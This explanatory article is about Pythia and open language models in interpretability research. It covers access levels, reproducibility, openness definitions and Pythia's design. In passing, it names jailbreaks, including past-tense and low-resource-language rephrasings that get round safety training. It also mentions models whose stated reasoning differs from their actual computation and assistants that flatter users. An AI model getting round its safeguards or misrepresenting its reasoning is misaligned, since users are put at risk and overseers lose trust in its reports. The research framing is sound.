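# Pythia and Open Language Models in Interpretability Research, and the Reproducibility of Work on Closed Models

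## What is inside a language model and how much outsiders can see

A language model is a computer program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such programs. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no engineer wrote by hand, and interpretability researchers try to work out how those numbers produce it. To do this they must examine a model's internal workings, which the companies behind the best-known assistants do not make public, so many of them study models that anyone can download. The non-profit group EleutherAI released one family of such models, Pythia, in 2023 for interpretability research. Pythia comes with its training data and with copies of the models saved throughout training. How much a scientist can learn about a model, and whether anyone else can check the result, depends a good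 deal on which of these materials its maker has released.

### One prompt through a transformer

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) uses a test sentence that goes back to work on human readers published in 2000 by the psychologists Glenberg and Robertson. Marissa has gone camping without her pillow, and as a substitute "she filled up an old sweater with" either leaves or water. Leaves would work, though most people wouldn't think of them first, but water would not. The test is whether a model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water".

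Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) divides such a model into the parts that turn text into numbers and a stack of blocks that process those numbers. First, the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers that serves as a starting description of the token, and adds information about word order. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers.

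The vectors pass through a series of layers (also called blocks), 12 of them in small GPT-2. Each token has its own vector, and each layer adds to it instead of replacing it. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, which move information between tokens. At the last token of the prompt, "with", a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one. The weights sum to one, and the head adds a weighted average of information from those positions to the vector at "with". One head might put most of its weight on "pillow" and another on "sweater". The rest of what the layer adds comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately.

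All the numbers a model computes while processing a given input are its activations, or internal states, for that input. The weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how the heads and feed-forward networks behave, stay the same from one prompt to the next.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "with" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

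p(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T)

Here s(w) is the score of token w, the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, with scores of 6 for "clothes", 4 for "leaves" and 1 for "water". At a temperature of 1, their probabilities would be about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "clothes" would rise to 98%. The program draws one word at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next word. Some systems also use nucleus sampling, which limits the draw to the most likely words, up to a chosen total probability.

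The pillow test needs only two of these scores. At a temperature of 1, the difference between them is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two words' probabilities, regardless of the other words' scores. In the toy example the difference is 3, so "leaves" is about twenty times as likely as "water", even though the model would usually print neither.

### Where the weights come from

Training starts from random weights. The training program runs the model on real text and, at each position, compares the model's probabilities with the word that follows. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. If a training passage continued the pillow sentence with "leaves", the toy model's loss would be 2.1, and with "water" it would be 5.1. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each shift, computed over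 a batch of passages, is a training step, and a long run has many thousands of them.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developers save at one point in training. The final weights contain no record of when they changed, so a researcher who wants to know when a model began to prefer "leaves" to "water" has to run the sentence through a series of checkpoints. Two training runs with otherwise identical recipes also produce different final weights if they use different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training.

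Developers usually train a model first on very large general collections of text, as Stoltz and colleagues describe, and then on narrower material such as question answering. This later training, called fine-tuning or post-training, changes how the model responds. For example, a model that has had only general training will continue the pillow sentence, whereas a chat model may offer Marissa camping advice.

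### Five levels of access

An outsider may have access to a model through an app, through an API (an interface that lets a program send inputs to a model on the provider's servers and receive outputs), or as downloadable files.

| Level | Type of access | What the pillow prompt yields |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Black-box | A reply from the whole product |
| API, text only | Black-box | Sampled text, with some control over settings |
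| API with token probabilities | Grey-box | Text, the probabilities of the printed tokens and sometimes of a few rivals |
| Downloadable weights | White-box | The probability of every token, and all activations |
| Weights with data, code and checkpoints | White-box, plus the training record | The same for each saved stage of training, and a search of the training text |

Someone who types the sentence into a chat app and gets "clothes" back has learned that the product can produce that word, but the language model is only one component of the product. The provider may also add a hidden system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text), web search, filters or a memory of earlier chats, and may use more than one model. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem, because an outsider cannot tell which component is responsible for an answer. They note that Claude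 is one of the few closed systems whose provider publishes any of the system prompt, and that small changes in a prompt can alter a model's output considerably.

Repeating the question is of limited help. With the toy probabilities, a hundred tries would produce "leaves" about twelve times and would probably not produce "water" at all. If the provider used nucleus sampling with a 95% cut-off, "water" would never appear, however many times the researcher asked, and the researcher could learn nothing about its underlying score from its absence. Asking the model for its probabilities is also unreliable because, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees that the figures a model writes match the ones it computes. The researcher can ask which of two sentences makes more sense, but that is a different task, answering a question about language, and earlier work suggests that it favours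 larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

Through a text API, a researcher can often write the system prompt, set the temperature, and run thousands of sentences automatically. The provider may still run undisclosed components between the request and the reply. According to Michaelov and colleagues, even APIs that expose sampling settings do not offer fully deterministic output.

Some APIs also return token probabilities. If the reply is "clothes" and the API lists only a few alternatives, the researcher may get a probability for "leaves" but not for "water", and so be unable to compare the two. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since the original GPT-3 and AI21's Jurassic-1, both now retired, that gives probabilities for tokens the user chooses. Grey-box access can also take other forms, such as fine-tuning a model on the provider's servers without seeing its weights.

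With downloaded weights, the pillow test only requires running the sentence once and reading off both probabilities. The researcher can also record the residual stream at every layer, see which earlier words each head drew on, and switch a head off to find out whether the gap between "leaves" and "water" shrinks. Switching off a head tests the mechanism directly, which is impossible with text output alone. Large models need expensive hardware, but services such as the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States give researchers free remote access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models.

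A researcher can't tell from the weights where the preference came from. Test sentences of this kind have been in print for decades, so a model may have been trained on this exact one, with "leaves" at the end. The high probability for "leaves" could then come from memorizing the text and have little to do with understanding sweaters and water. To check, the researcher needs to search the training data. With the training code as well, and enough computing power, the researcher could remove the sentence and train the model again.

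### Closed, open-weight and fully open

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its provider's app or API. This definition covers the top three rows of the table, though Michaelov and colleagues apply the term only to systems that return nothing but text. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, along with its tokenizer and the code to run it. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and, usually, checkpoints. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build the OLMo models, classes Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek as open-weight, and Pythia and OLMo as fully open. Nvidia's Nemotron falls between the two groups because Nvidia releases much of the data but not all of it.

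The best-known formal standard comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open-source software. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system. To make this possible, developers must provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They must list the public data and say where to get it, but they may describe data they cannot legally share instead of releasing it. The definition mentions checkpoints only as an example of what the parameters might include.

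The data clause is a compromise. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* argues that laws permitting training on medical or copyrighted material often forbid passing it on, and that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Critics reply that anything less than full data gives up full reproducibility. The critics have a point about interpretability, since nobody can search a description of the data for the pillow sentence. A model could meet the definition and still not be fully open in the sense used above.

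A model listed as fully open can still fail the definition, because the definition also covers legal terms. Lambert lists BLOOM, a large community-built model from 2022, as fully open, but volunteers who tried out the definition on existing models judged that BLOOM would probably pass only if its licence changed. An acceptable licence does not make up for missing data, either. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that five of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla survey have a licence that the Initiative approves, but adds that this does not mean they meet the AI definition.

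A later edition of that survey, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe that the definition requires. This finding comes from Mozilla's own analysis in August 2026. The ten criteria that accompany it come from the Open Source Initiative's older definition for software, which covers matters such as redistribution and has no clause on training data. The finding also depends on which releases Mozilla counted as notable, and fully open models do exist. In the volunteers' trial, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 all passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, although the Open Source Initiative stresses that these results are not certifications. Mozilla itself praises a Swiss consortium for releasing the weights, data and training code of a national model.

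Some groups avoid a single label for openness. The European Open Source AI Index rates each model on fourteen dimensions, and Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* describes openness as a gradient that can differ for data, code, weights and documentation. This approach suits research better than a yes or no because each kind of study needs particular components, such as the weights for the pillow test and the training data for the sentence search.

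### Reproducibility and replication

An experiment is reproducible if another researcher can run it again on the same model. Replication means reaching the same conclusion with a different model or new data. Not everyone uses the words this way. Michaelov and colleagues, for example, write that work on a retired model can no longer be "replicated", but by the definitions here, such work is no longer reproducible.

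To reproduce the pillow experiment, a second researcher would load the same weights, run the same sentences and compare the gaps in probability. The results may still differ slightly, because they can shift with the hardware, the software version and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory). Researchers who use open weights can report these details, but providers of closed models rarely disclose them. To replicate the finding, the researcher would instead write new sentences about improvised pillows and tools, or try the old ones on another model.

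A result can pass one of these checks and fail the other. A preference for "leaves" might reappear every time someone runs the original model but be absent from every other model, perhaps because of an accident in one training run. Stoltz and colleagues argue that reliable replication depends on being able to reproduce the original task. In the pillow case, for example, if a newer model favours "water", a researcher who can rerun the old one can find out whether the two models differ or the first report was wrong. Researchers can no longer do this once the provider has withdrawn the old model.

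## Three views of how much access research needs

Researchers disagree about how much of this material a study needs. EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit that makes the OLMo models, argue that it needs the whole training record, because the final weights do not show why a model turned out as it did. Others are content with open weights, which let them work on more capable models. People who test commercial systems for safety look for ways to study closed models, because the most widely used models are closed.

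### Early calls to avoid closed models

A natural language processing paper that proposes a new method normally compares it with an existing system, called a baseline. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with almost no technical detail, authors worried that reviewers would expect to see it in every comparison. The next month, in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, Rogers (2023) proposed that reviewers should not require any baseline that is not "open and reasonably reproducible".

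A model counted as open if users could download it, run it offline and pass it on to others, and if its makers had documented the training data of each version. It was reasonably reproducible if they had published enough for someone with the right computers to retrain it. BLOOM qualified, although retraining it would take a supercomputer. This standard is stricter than open weights, because a model that anyone can download still counts as closed if its makers have not documented its training data.

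Rogers points out that a team that modifies the transformer and beats GPT-4 on some test cannot tell whether OpenAI already uses the same modification, whether the difference comes from model size, data or a lucky random seed, or whether GPT-4 had trained on the test questions. New tests don't stay uncontaminated for long either, because if a provider trains on what users send it, one careless researcher can spoil a benchmark for everyone. OpenAI left a large test collection called BIG-bench out of its GPT-4 report because of contamination, but included results for a graduate admissions writing exam that was fully contaminated.

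The same doubt affects studies of what a model can do. People were surprised that ChatGPT could play chess, though badly. Rogers replied that if its training text contained a lot of chess, the finding is more informative about the text than about language models. Studies of bias had a different problem. A company could quickly patch the outputs that researchers reported without changing the underlying data.

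This left closed models with a small role in technical papers, as proof that some combination of current methods and data could reach a certain score. Rogers still called independent analysis of commercial systems "strictly necessary", and recommended studying how people use them and documenting the harm they cause, since a company can't invalidate such findings by patching a few outputs.

Others made similar appeals. According to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, the political scientist Arthur Spirling warned that companies might change their training data or business models at any time, and proposed that researchers build open models together. Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) called for explicit justification, not a ban, in *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*. Ollion, Shen and colleagues (2024) weighed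 the merits and limits of closed models for social science in *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research*. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) urged psychologists to prioritize open models and to standardize how they report their use of any model.

These appeals have had a limited effect. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main computational linguistics conferences, advises reviewers not to ask for closed baselines, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no other venue with a policy on studying closed models. According to surveys they cite, researchers often work with closed models, and in many areas more often than before.

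Researchers use closed models because they are easy to use and often cheap, and because a paper that leaves them out may report progress on a task that a commercial product already does well. Michaelov and colleagues partly accept the second reason. They allow a closed model as an upper baseline, much as translation researchers have long compared their systems with Google Translate, provided nobody treats the score as stable. They give less weight to convenience, since an easy experiment is of little use if nobody can draw a reliable conclusion from it.

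### The case for the whole training record

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find that AI developers train models on lightly curated data and then try to remove any misbehaviour by fine-tuning, much as film crews leave mistakes to "fix it in post". These repairs are often fragile. Users have got round safety training by putting a request in the past tense or in a language with little text online, and further fine-tuning can weaken it even when the data is harmless.

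Biderman, who works at EleutherAI, and the other authors want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, as well as how the finished model produces it. One of their examples is selective neurons, which respond to one class of output and little else. These neurons seemed a promising place to start interpreting networks because each had an obvious meaning, but later experiments showed that they made networks perform worse. Researchers then found the explanation by studying the training process. The neurons were remnants of an early stage of learning.

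Naomi Saphra, a co-author of that paper, has made this case for years. Saphra's earlier essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, compared studying finished models to biology without evolution, and warned that without a system's history it is "difficult to distinguish a pleasing story from a useful analysis". Saphra later told Quanta Magazine (2025) that people who don't understand a model's origins "don't understand why anything works". Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, prefers a comparison with child development, where psychologists use the order in which children reach certain milestones to help work out how they learn language. Trott admits that much of his own earlier work looked only at final checkpoints, and does not expect studying training to settle every dispute about what models can do.

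Biderman and colleagues would measure progress by what researchers can do with their theories. Researchers should first be able to predict a property of a model before its training run ends, then change course during the run, and eventually design a run that reliably produces the property they want. Developers can already estimate a model's final loss from its size and computing budget, using formulas called scaling laws. They cannot yet predict most biases or which passages a model will memorize. Learning to do so will require access to the training data and to checkpoints saved during training.

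Ai2 adds a practical reason to release more than the final weights in its announcement of *Olmo 3*, a recent model family. Someone who wants a model with specialist knowledge, in medicine for example, may need to add that knowledge in the middle of training, which isn't possible with the final weights alone. Ai2 therefore releases every stage, checkpoint, dataset and piece of software that went into the model, which together it calls the model flow.

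This is a good argument for studying training, but it does not show that every developer must publish everything. Company staff can study their own training runs in private. If the lessons of one well-documented suite hold elsewhere, researchers may need only a few fully open models. Some checks based on the idea of training history also require very little of that history. Biderman and colleagues note that certain interpretability methods give plausible-looking results even on networks with random weights, which casts doubt on what those methods find in trained networks. A researcher with an open-weight model can test for this by replacing the model's weights with random numbers.

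### The case for open weights

Michaelov and colleagues consider open weights enough for evaluating and comparing models, and for many questions about how models work, but they recommend fully open models where possible. One of them, Catherine Arnett of EleutherAI, also co-wrote the paper on training dynamics, so the views do not come from opposing groups. The views differ over what to give up when no model offers everything researchers want.

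Researchers who choose open-weight models give up the training record to study more capable models. A small model may not show the behaviour a safety researcher wants to explain, such as refusing a dangerous request, giving in to a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round its safeguards), or writing out reasoning that differs from the computation behind its answer. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides tools for studying every model in the company's open-weight Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including the chat models. It supplies sparse autoencoders for every layer, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features. The company calls this access crucial for "real-world safety problems that only arise in larger, modern LLMs". Its interpretability team writes in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that the newer model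 family should allow analysis of more complex behaviour.

Google DeepMind's own example is at most suggestive. C2S Scale, a 27-billion-parameter model, helped scientists find a possible route to a new cancer therapy, but Google DeepMind did not train the Gemma Scope tools on that model. The release shows how much work a popular open-weight model can attract. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to make the tools, which few universities could do, and anyone can now download the results. Neuronpedia, a website where people share and browse such tools, also lists sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

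The same site lists tools for Olmo 3, whose larger version has 32 billion parameters, more than the largest Gemma 3. Researchers can therefore study a model of that size and also have a record of its training. Ai2 reports that its Olmo 3 base models are competitive with Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, and that its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to Qwen 3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. But developers release open-weight models more often than fully open ones. In Lambert's October 2026 lists, the newest dated fully open model is Olmo 3, from November 2025, while the open-weight timeline continues through Kimi K3 in July 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August.

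### The case for studying closed models directly

Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, Gemini and similar products. If one of these products gives dangerous medical advice or flatters users into bad decisions, a study of Pythia will not reveal it. Michaelov and colleagues agree that researchers who want to know how AI affects people should generally study the systems those people use. A single documented case of harm can matter immediately, even if nobody knows how often such harm occurs.

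Safety evaluators have a further reason. A government that wants to know whether a company's next model could help someone build a weapon needs a test of that model. Developers increasingly use outside evaluations to show that a model is safe enough to release, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes them. Yet evaluators often get limited access, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* argues, and this makes their work less rigorous and their conclusions less certain. The paper, published in 2026, proposes three levels of access:

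- Black-box access to the model, with minimal information about it
- Grey-box access, with substantial information
- White-box access, with comprehensive information

White-box access would probably give the most accurate risk assessment. The proposal reserves it for cases such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a release decision that depends on the assessment, or for cases where technical tools can protect the company's secrets.

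Controlled access goes back at least to Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). They accepted that developers had commercial reasons and a growing fear of misuse for keeping their best models closed, and asked how outsiders could still get enough access for safety research. The developers' own staff already have the weights, the data and any saved checkpoints, so they can run experiments that nobody else can. Biderman and colleagues worry about how this shapes the field. In their view, companies' production needs and anxieties about advanced AI push interpretability towards explaining individual outputs of finished models, and away from asking how the models came to behave as they do.

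In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who all work at the AI company Martian, propose a compromise. They would require large AI companies to release small "analog" models, trained in a similar way to their best closed models and distilled from them, meaning that the small model learns from the large one's outputs. Outsiders could then examine a similar model while the commercial one stayed private. The proposal depends heavily on their claim that safety and interpretability methods developed on such models generalize well to the largest systems.

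### Which questions need which access

Michaelov and colleagues say how much access research needs depends on what the researcher wants to infer. The table below lists their six research goals and their answer for each, along with a chess question added for each.

| Research goal | Example question | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Can any AI system play a whole game without an illegal move? | Yes | Yes |
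| Generating solutions that others can verify | What is the forced checkmate in this position? | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation | What share of 1,000 chess puzzles does this model solve? | Only in principle | Yes |
| Model comparison | Does this model solve more of them than that one? | Only in principle | Yes |
| Behavioural interpretability | Does the model keep track of the board or repeat familiar games? | Only in principle | Yes |
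| Mechanistic interpretability | Which parts of the model represent where the pieces are? | No | Sometimes |

One complete game without an illegal move answers the existence question, whatever system produced it, but doesn't show that the system could do it again. Readers can verify a forced checkmate without trusting the system, because an ordinary chess program can check every reply. Michaelov and colleagues put mathematical proofs in the same category.

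A score on 1,000 puzzles is different, because readers will take it as a guide to how the model will do next time. The provider of a closed model may change what runs under the same name, so the score reliably describes only the day of the test. Comparing two products adds the credit assignment problem. If one of them secretly consults a chess engine, the researcher cannot know that they have compared a language model with a chess engine. They could still say which product did better, but not why.

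A researcher could test whether a model keeps track of the chessboard by setting up unusual positions and comparing the probabilities it gives to legal and illegal moves. Most closed systems do not return those probabilities, which Michaelov and colleagues call the information restriction problem. Finding the parts of the model that represent the pieces requires internal access. The researcher would look for a pattern in the activations that corresponds to, say, a bishop's square, alter it, and see whether the model's next move changes accordingly. Text output alone does not allow this, which is why the answer is "No".

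The "Yes" for open weights in the fifth row is too generous. As with the pillow sentence, the supposedly unusual positions may have been in the training data, and researchers could not tell from the weights. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in the paper's checklist for authors and reviewers, where they say that interpretability claims require enough information about a model's design, including its training data, to rule out such a confound. By their own standard, open weights are sometimes insufficient for behavioural questions as well as mechanistic ones.

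The table also has only two columns for access, so it leaves out what researchers could do with an API that returns some probabilities, or with supervised access to a company's weights. The "No" in the last row reflects what providers offer today. If a company let an outside auditor read activations, the auditor could look for the bishop too, although other researchers might be unable to repeat the experiment.

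### Where the views disagree on facts

Some of the disagreement is about priorities, which experiments can't settle. A regulator deciding on next month's release and a scientist studying how grammar develops in a network have good reason to want different things. But much of the disagreement is about questions that researchers can test.

The value of access to a model's weights depends on whether researchers can learn things from its internal states that they would miss in a careful study of its outputs, and on whether auditors who can see those states find more problems in practice. If auditors rarely find more, an API may be enough for most safety work, and the case for demanding more access from companies is weaker.

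EleutherAI and Ai2's position holds only if having checkpoints, repeated training runs and known training data changes researchers' conclusions often enough to justify using a less capable model. Otherwise, Qwen or Gemma would usually serve as well as Pythia.

How much access research needs also depends on whether findings from small open models hold for larger ones. Upadhyay and colleagues say that methods carry over, while Google DeepMind says that some safety problems appear only in larger models. Biderman and colleagues themselves note that when researchers find a circuit (a set of components that together perform a task) in the smallest GPT-2, they usually don't know whether the next size up has it.

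For closed models, the unresolved questions are how often they change or disappear after researchers publish work on them, whether providers could keep a version fixed, and whether outsiders could examine private weights without risking a leak.

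## How the Pythia suite was built and what later suites release

By 2022 researchers could download several families of language models, but none was well suited to studying how models develop. To find out whether larger models begin to prefer "leaves" to "water" in the pillow test earlier in training than smaller ones do, a researcher needs models of several sizes, with checkpoints from the same points in training. The models should also differ as little as possible apart from size. If the larger ones were trained on different text, or on the same text in a different order, that difference could explain the result.

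In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) looked for existing models that met three requirements. First, the models and their training data had to be public. Second, every model had to be trained on the same text in the same order, and researchers had to be able to identify exactly which text each checkpoint had been trained on. Third, the models had to span several orders of magnitude in size and share a consistent design that stayed reasonably close to common practice for large models.

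### Why existing suites fell short

| Suite | Sizes | Checkpoints (for the model with fewest) | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | Six, 125M to 20B | 30 | Models differ in code, tokenizer and data order |
| OPT | Nine, 125M to 175B | 2 | Training data is not public |
| BLOOM | Five, 560M to 176B | 8 | Data only on application, with small differences between models |
| Pythia | Eight, 70M to 12B | 154 | |

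Researchers often treated EleutherAI's earlier GPT-Neo models as a suite, although EleutherAI had built them at different times with different tools. Meta kept OPT's training data private and put few of its intermediate checkpoints online.

BLOOM came closer to training every model on the same text in the same order. Its developers mostly used one known order, but when a run became unstable, they rewound it and skipped the text where the trouble had started. The models therefore did not all train on exactly the same text, and the developers did not document the differences.

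The criteria favour Pythia, which is unsurprising because its developers chose them. OPT and BLOOM both include models more than ten times as large as Pythia's largest, and researchers who want to study models of that size cannot do so with 154 checkpoints of a smaller one.

### Eight sizes

| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Layers | Vector length | Heads per layer | GPU-hours to train once |
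|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19 million | 6 | 512 | 8 | 510 |
| 160M | 85 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 1,030 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 2,540 |
| 1B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 4,830 |
| 1.4B | 1.2 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 7,120 |
| 2.8B | 2.5 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 14,240 |
| 6.9B | 6.4 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 33,500 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 72,300 |

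The embeddings are two tables, each with one vector per token. The model takes its starting vectors from the first and uses the second to compute the scores at the end. Many models save space by using one table for both. Pythia keeps the two tables separate, or "untied", because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability research easier.

In small models, these tables contain most of the parameters. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, each table has about 26 million parameters, so the two together have about 51 million of the smallest model's 70 million. In the 12B model, they account for only about 4%. Biderman and colleagues therefore recommend measuring size by the parameter count without embeddings for most analyses. By that count, the largest model is 600 times as large as the smallest, compared with about 170 times by the sizes in their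 names.

The models do not all have the same proportions, however. The 410M model has 24 layers, while the 1B model has only 16, with attention heads four times as wide, so a researcher who finds a difference between the two has to consider depth as well as size. Five of the eight models match a model in the OPT or GPT-Neo families in architecture and number of non-embedding parameters, which allows direct comparisons but makes the progression within Pythia less regular.

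EleutherAI also made one design choice that it expected to hurt the smaller models. In a standard transformer layer, the feed-forward network reads each token's vector after the attention heads have added to it. In Pythia, both read the same vector and add their results to it, so the feed-forward network can't use the output of the heads in its own layer. This speeds up training, and developers were starting to use it in the largest models, but the usual advice was to avoid it below about 6 billion parameters. EleutherAI used it at every size so that the small and large models wouldn't also differ in design.

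### Two versions of the training data

All the Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a curated collection of mostly English text. Anyone could download it at the time, though its original host later took it down. Other developers had used it widely, and models trained on it did better on tests than models trained on popular collections of crawled web pages.

The team considered a multilingual dataset but did not feel able to judge the quality of text in so many languages. No multilingual dataset was as widely used as the Pile, and tests for other languages were much less comprehensive than those for English. Pythia is therefore a poor choice for studying how models learn languages other than English.

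EleutherAI trained each model size twice, once on the Pile as published and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed, which reduced the text from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens, so training left out roughly a tenth of the full Pile but went through the deduplicated copy almost one and a half times. Counting a phrase in the full Pile therefore gives the wrong figure for how often it appeared in either version's training.

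The difference in repetition also complicates comparisons between the two versions. From about step 99,000, the deduplicated models were training on text for a second time, which is part of what deduplication is meant to prevent. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing checkpoints from just before that step. In EleutherAI's own tests, deduplication brought no clear benefit. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the finished 12B models scored 70.5% when trained on data with duplicates and 71.0% when trained without them.

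### From a checkpoint back to the text

Each training step uses a batch of 1,024 passages, and each passage is 2,048 tokens long. The totals are:

1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 tokens per step

2,097,152 × 143,000 steps = 299,892,736,000 tokens

The total matches the roughly 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used for GPT-3 and Meta for OPT. Every Pythia model also uses the same batch size, so models of all sizes have seen the same text at a given step. Developers normally train small models with smaller batches because they believe large ones prevent these models from learning properly. EleutherAI used batches four to eight times the usual size for its models below 1 billion parameters and did not see this problem. The larger batches also let it train the smallest model on 32 GPUs instead of 4, which cut the training time.

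EleutherAI saved each model before training (step 0), at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, for a total of 154 checkpoints. The ten checkpoints from step 1 to step 512 all fall within the first 0.4% of training, so researchers can follow changes that finish before step 1,000. The step 0 checkpoint contains the model's actual random starting weights, so researchers can use it to test interpretability methods on an untrained network.

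The data loader is the part of the training program that selects the text for each step. EleutherAI published the text in the tokenized form that the loader used, along with a script that rebuilds the loader exactly, so researchers can print or save the batch from any step. The order is fixed, so if the passages are numbered from zero, step *t* uses passages 1,024 × (*t* − 1) to 1,024 × *t* − 1.

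Suppose a search of the training text found the pillow sentence in passage 50,000,000. At 1,024 passages per step, the models trained on it at step 48,829. The researcher could compare each model's preference for "leaves" at steps 48,000 and 49,000. A jump at the second checkpoint would suggest that the models learned the answer from that passage, but a preference already present at step 48,000 would need another explanation.

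The same method works in reverse. If a model lacks some ability at step 65,000 and has it at step 66,000, it was trained on passages 66,560,000 to 67,583,999 in between. Those passages contain 2.1 billion tokens, far too many to read but less than 1% of the training data. The cause may not be in those passages, because an ability can depend on something the model has been learning slowly since the start. To test a suspected cause, a researcher can go back to an earlier checkpoint, change the text and resume training. Biderman and colleagues did this in a case study on gender bias. They also used the checkpoints and data order in case studies on memorization and on how often terms appear in the training data.

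### What consistency cost

The choices that EleutherAI expected to hurt performance did little harm. Biderman and colleagues found that Pythia performed about as well as OPT and BLOOM models of similar size on eight common tests. This was true even of the small models, despite the large batches and the changed layer design.

This comparison is with other models of the time, which were not very good. On the harder of the two ARC sets of school science questions, the 12B model scored 32%, where guessing would give about 25%. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, no size beat chance by more than about a point. On a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, five of the eight models scored exactly 36.5%, probably because they gave the same answer to every question. Researchers can't use a suite to study how an ability develops if none of its models acquires it.

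The gap between Pythia and current models has since widened. According to *Olmicro* (2026), a Korean summary of a technical report on a newer suite from Ai2, Pythia's 12B model scores at chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, and below 5% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. It can process at most 2,048 tokens at once and was trained in only one stage, whereas developers now use several.

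Training every Pythia model on the same amount of text also makes it harder to compare finished models of different sizes. The 70M model was trained on about 16,000 tokens for each parameter outside the embeddings, and the 12B model on only about 26. A widely used rule of thumb from a 2022 DeepMind study of a model called Chinchilla is that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The 12B model is close to that ratio, and the 70M model's ratio is hundreds of times higher. The small models had therefore probably learned most of what they could by the end of training, while the large ones may still have been improving.

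Training all eight sizes of Pythia once took 136,070 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s. The 12B model accounted for more than half of that, and the six smallest models together accounted for 22%. EleutherAI trained every size on two versions of the data, then retrained them all after finding problems in the first attempt, which brought the total to 544,280 GPU-hours. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, provided the computing power.

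EleutherAI decided against training each model several times with different random seeds. Doing this rigorously, with 25 seeds, would have cost about $10 million, or $400,000 for each run of all eight sizes. Researchers therefore can't tell from the original suite whether a result depends on the random seed. A later project, PolyPythias, made this possible for some of the smaller models.

### Corrections and retrained models

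EleutherAI published a preliminary version of the Pythia models, now called v0, while the work was still going on, and replaced it after finding inconsistencies. Three sizes (160M, 410M and 1.4B) had trained with batches of 4 million tokens and the rest with 2 million, so by step 10,000 those three had trained on twice as much text as the others. The learning rate, which controls how far each step shifts the weights, fell to 10% of its starting value in models up to 2.8B but to zero in the two largest. A difference between those two and the others could therefore have come from the learning-rate schedule rather than from size.

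EleutherAI retrained the whole suite, using the same batch size and kind of learning-rate schedule for every model, and added the checkpoints from step 0 to step 512. On 31 March 2023 it replaced the old files with the new ones. Biderman and colleagues reran all their experiments on the new models and found that the changes had not significantly affected the results.

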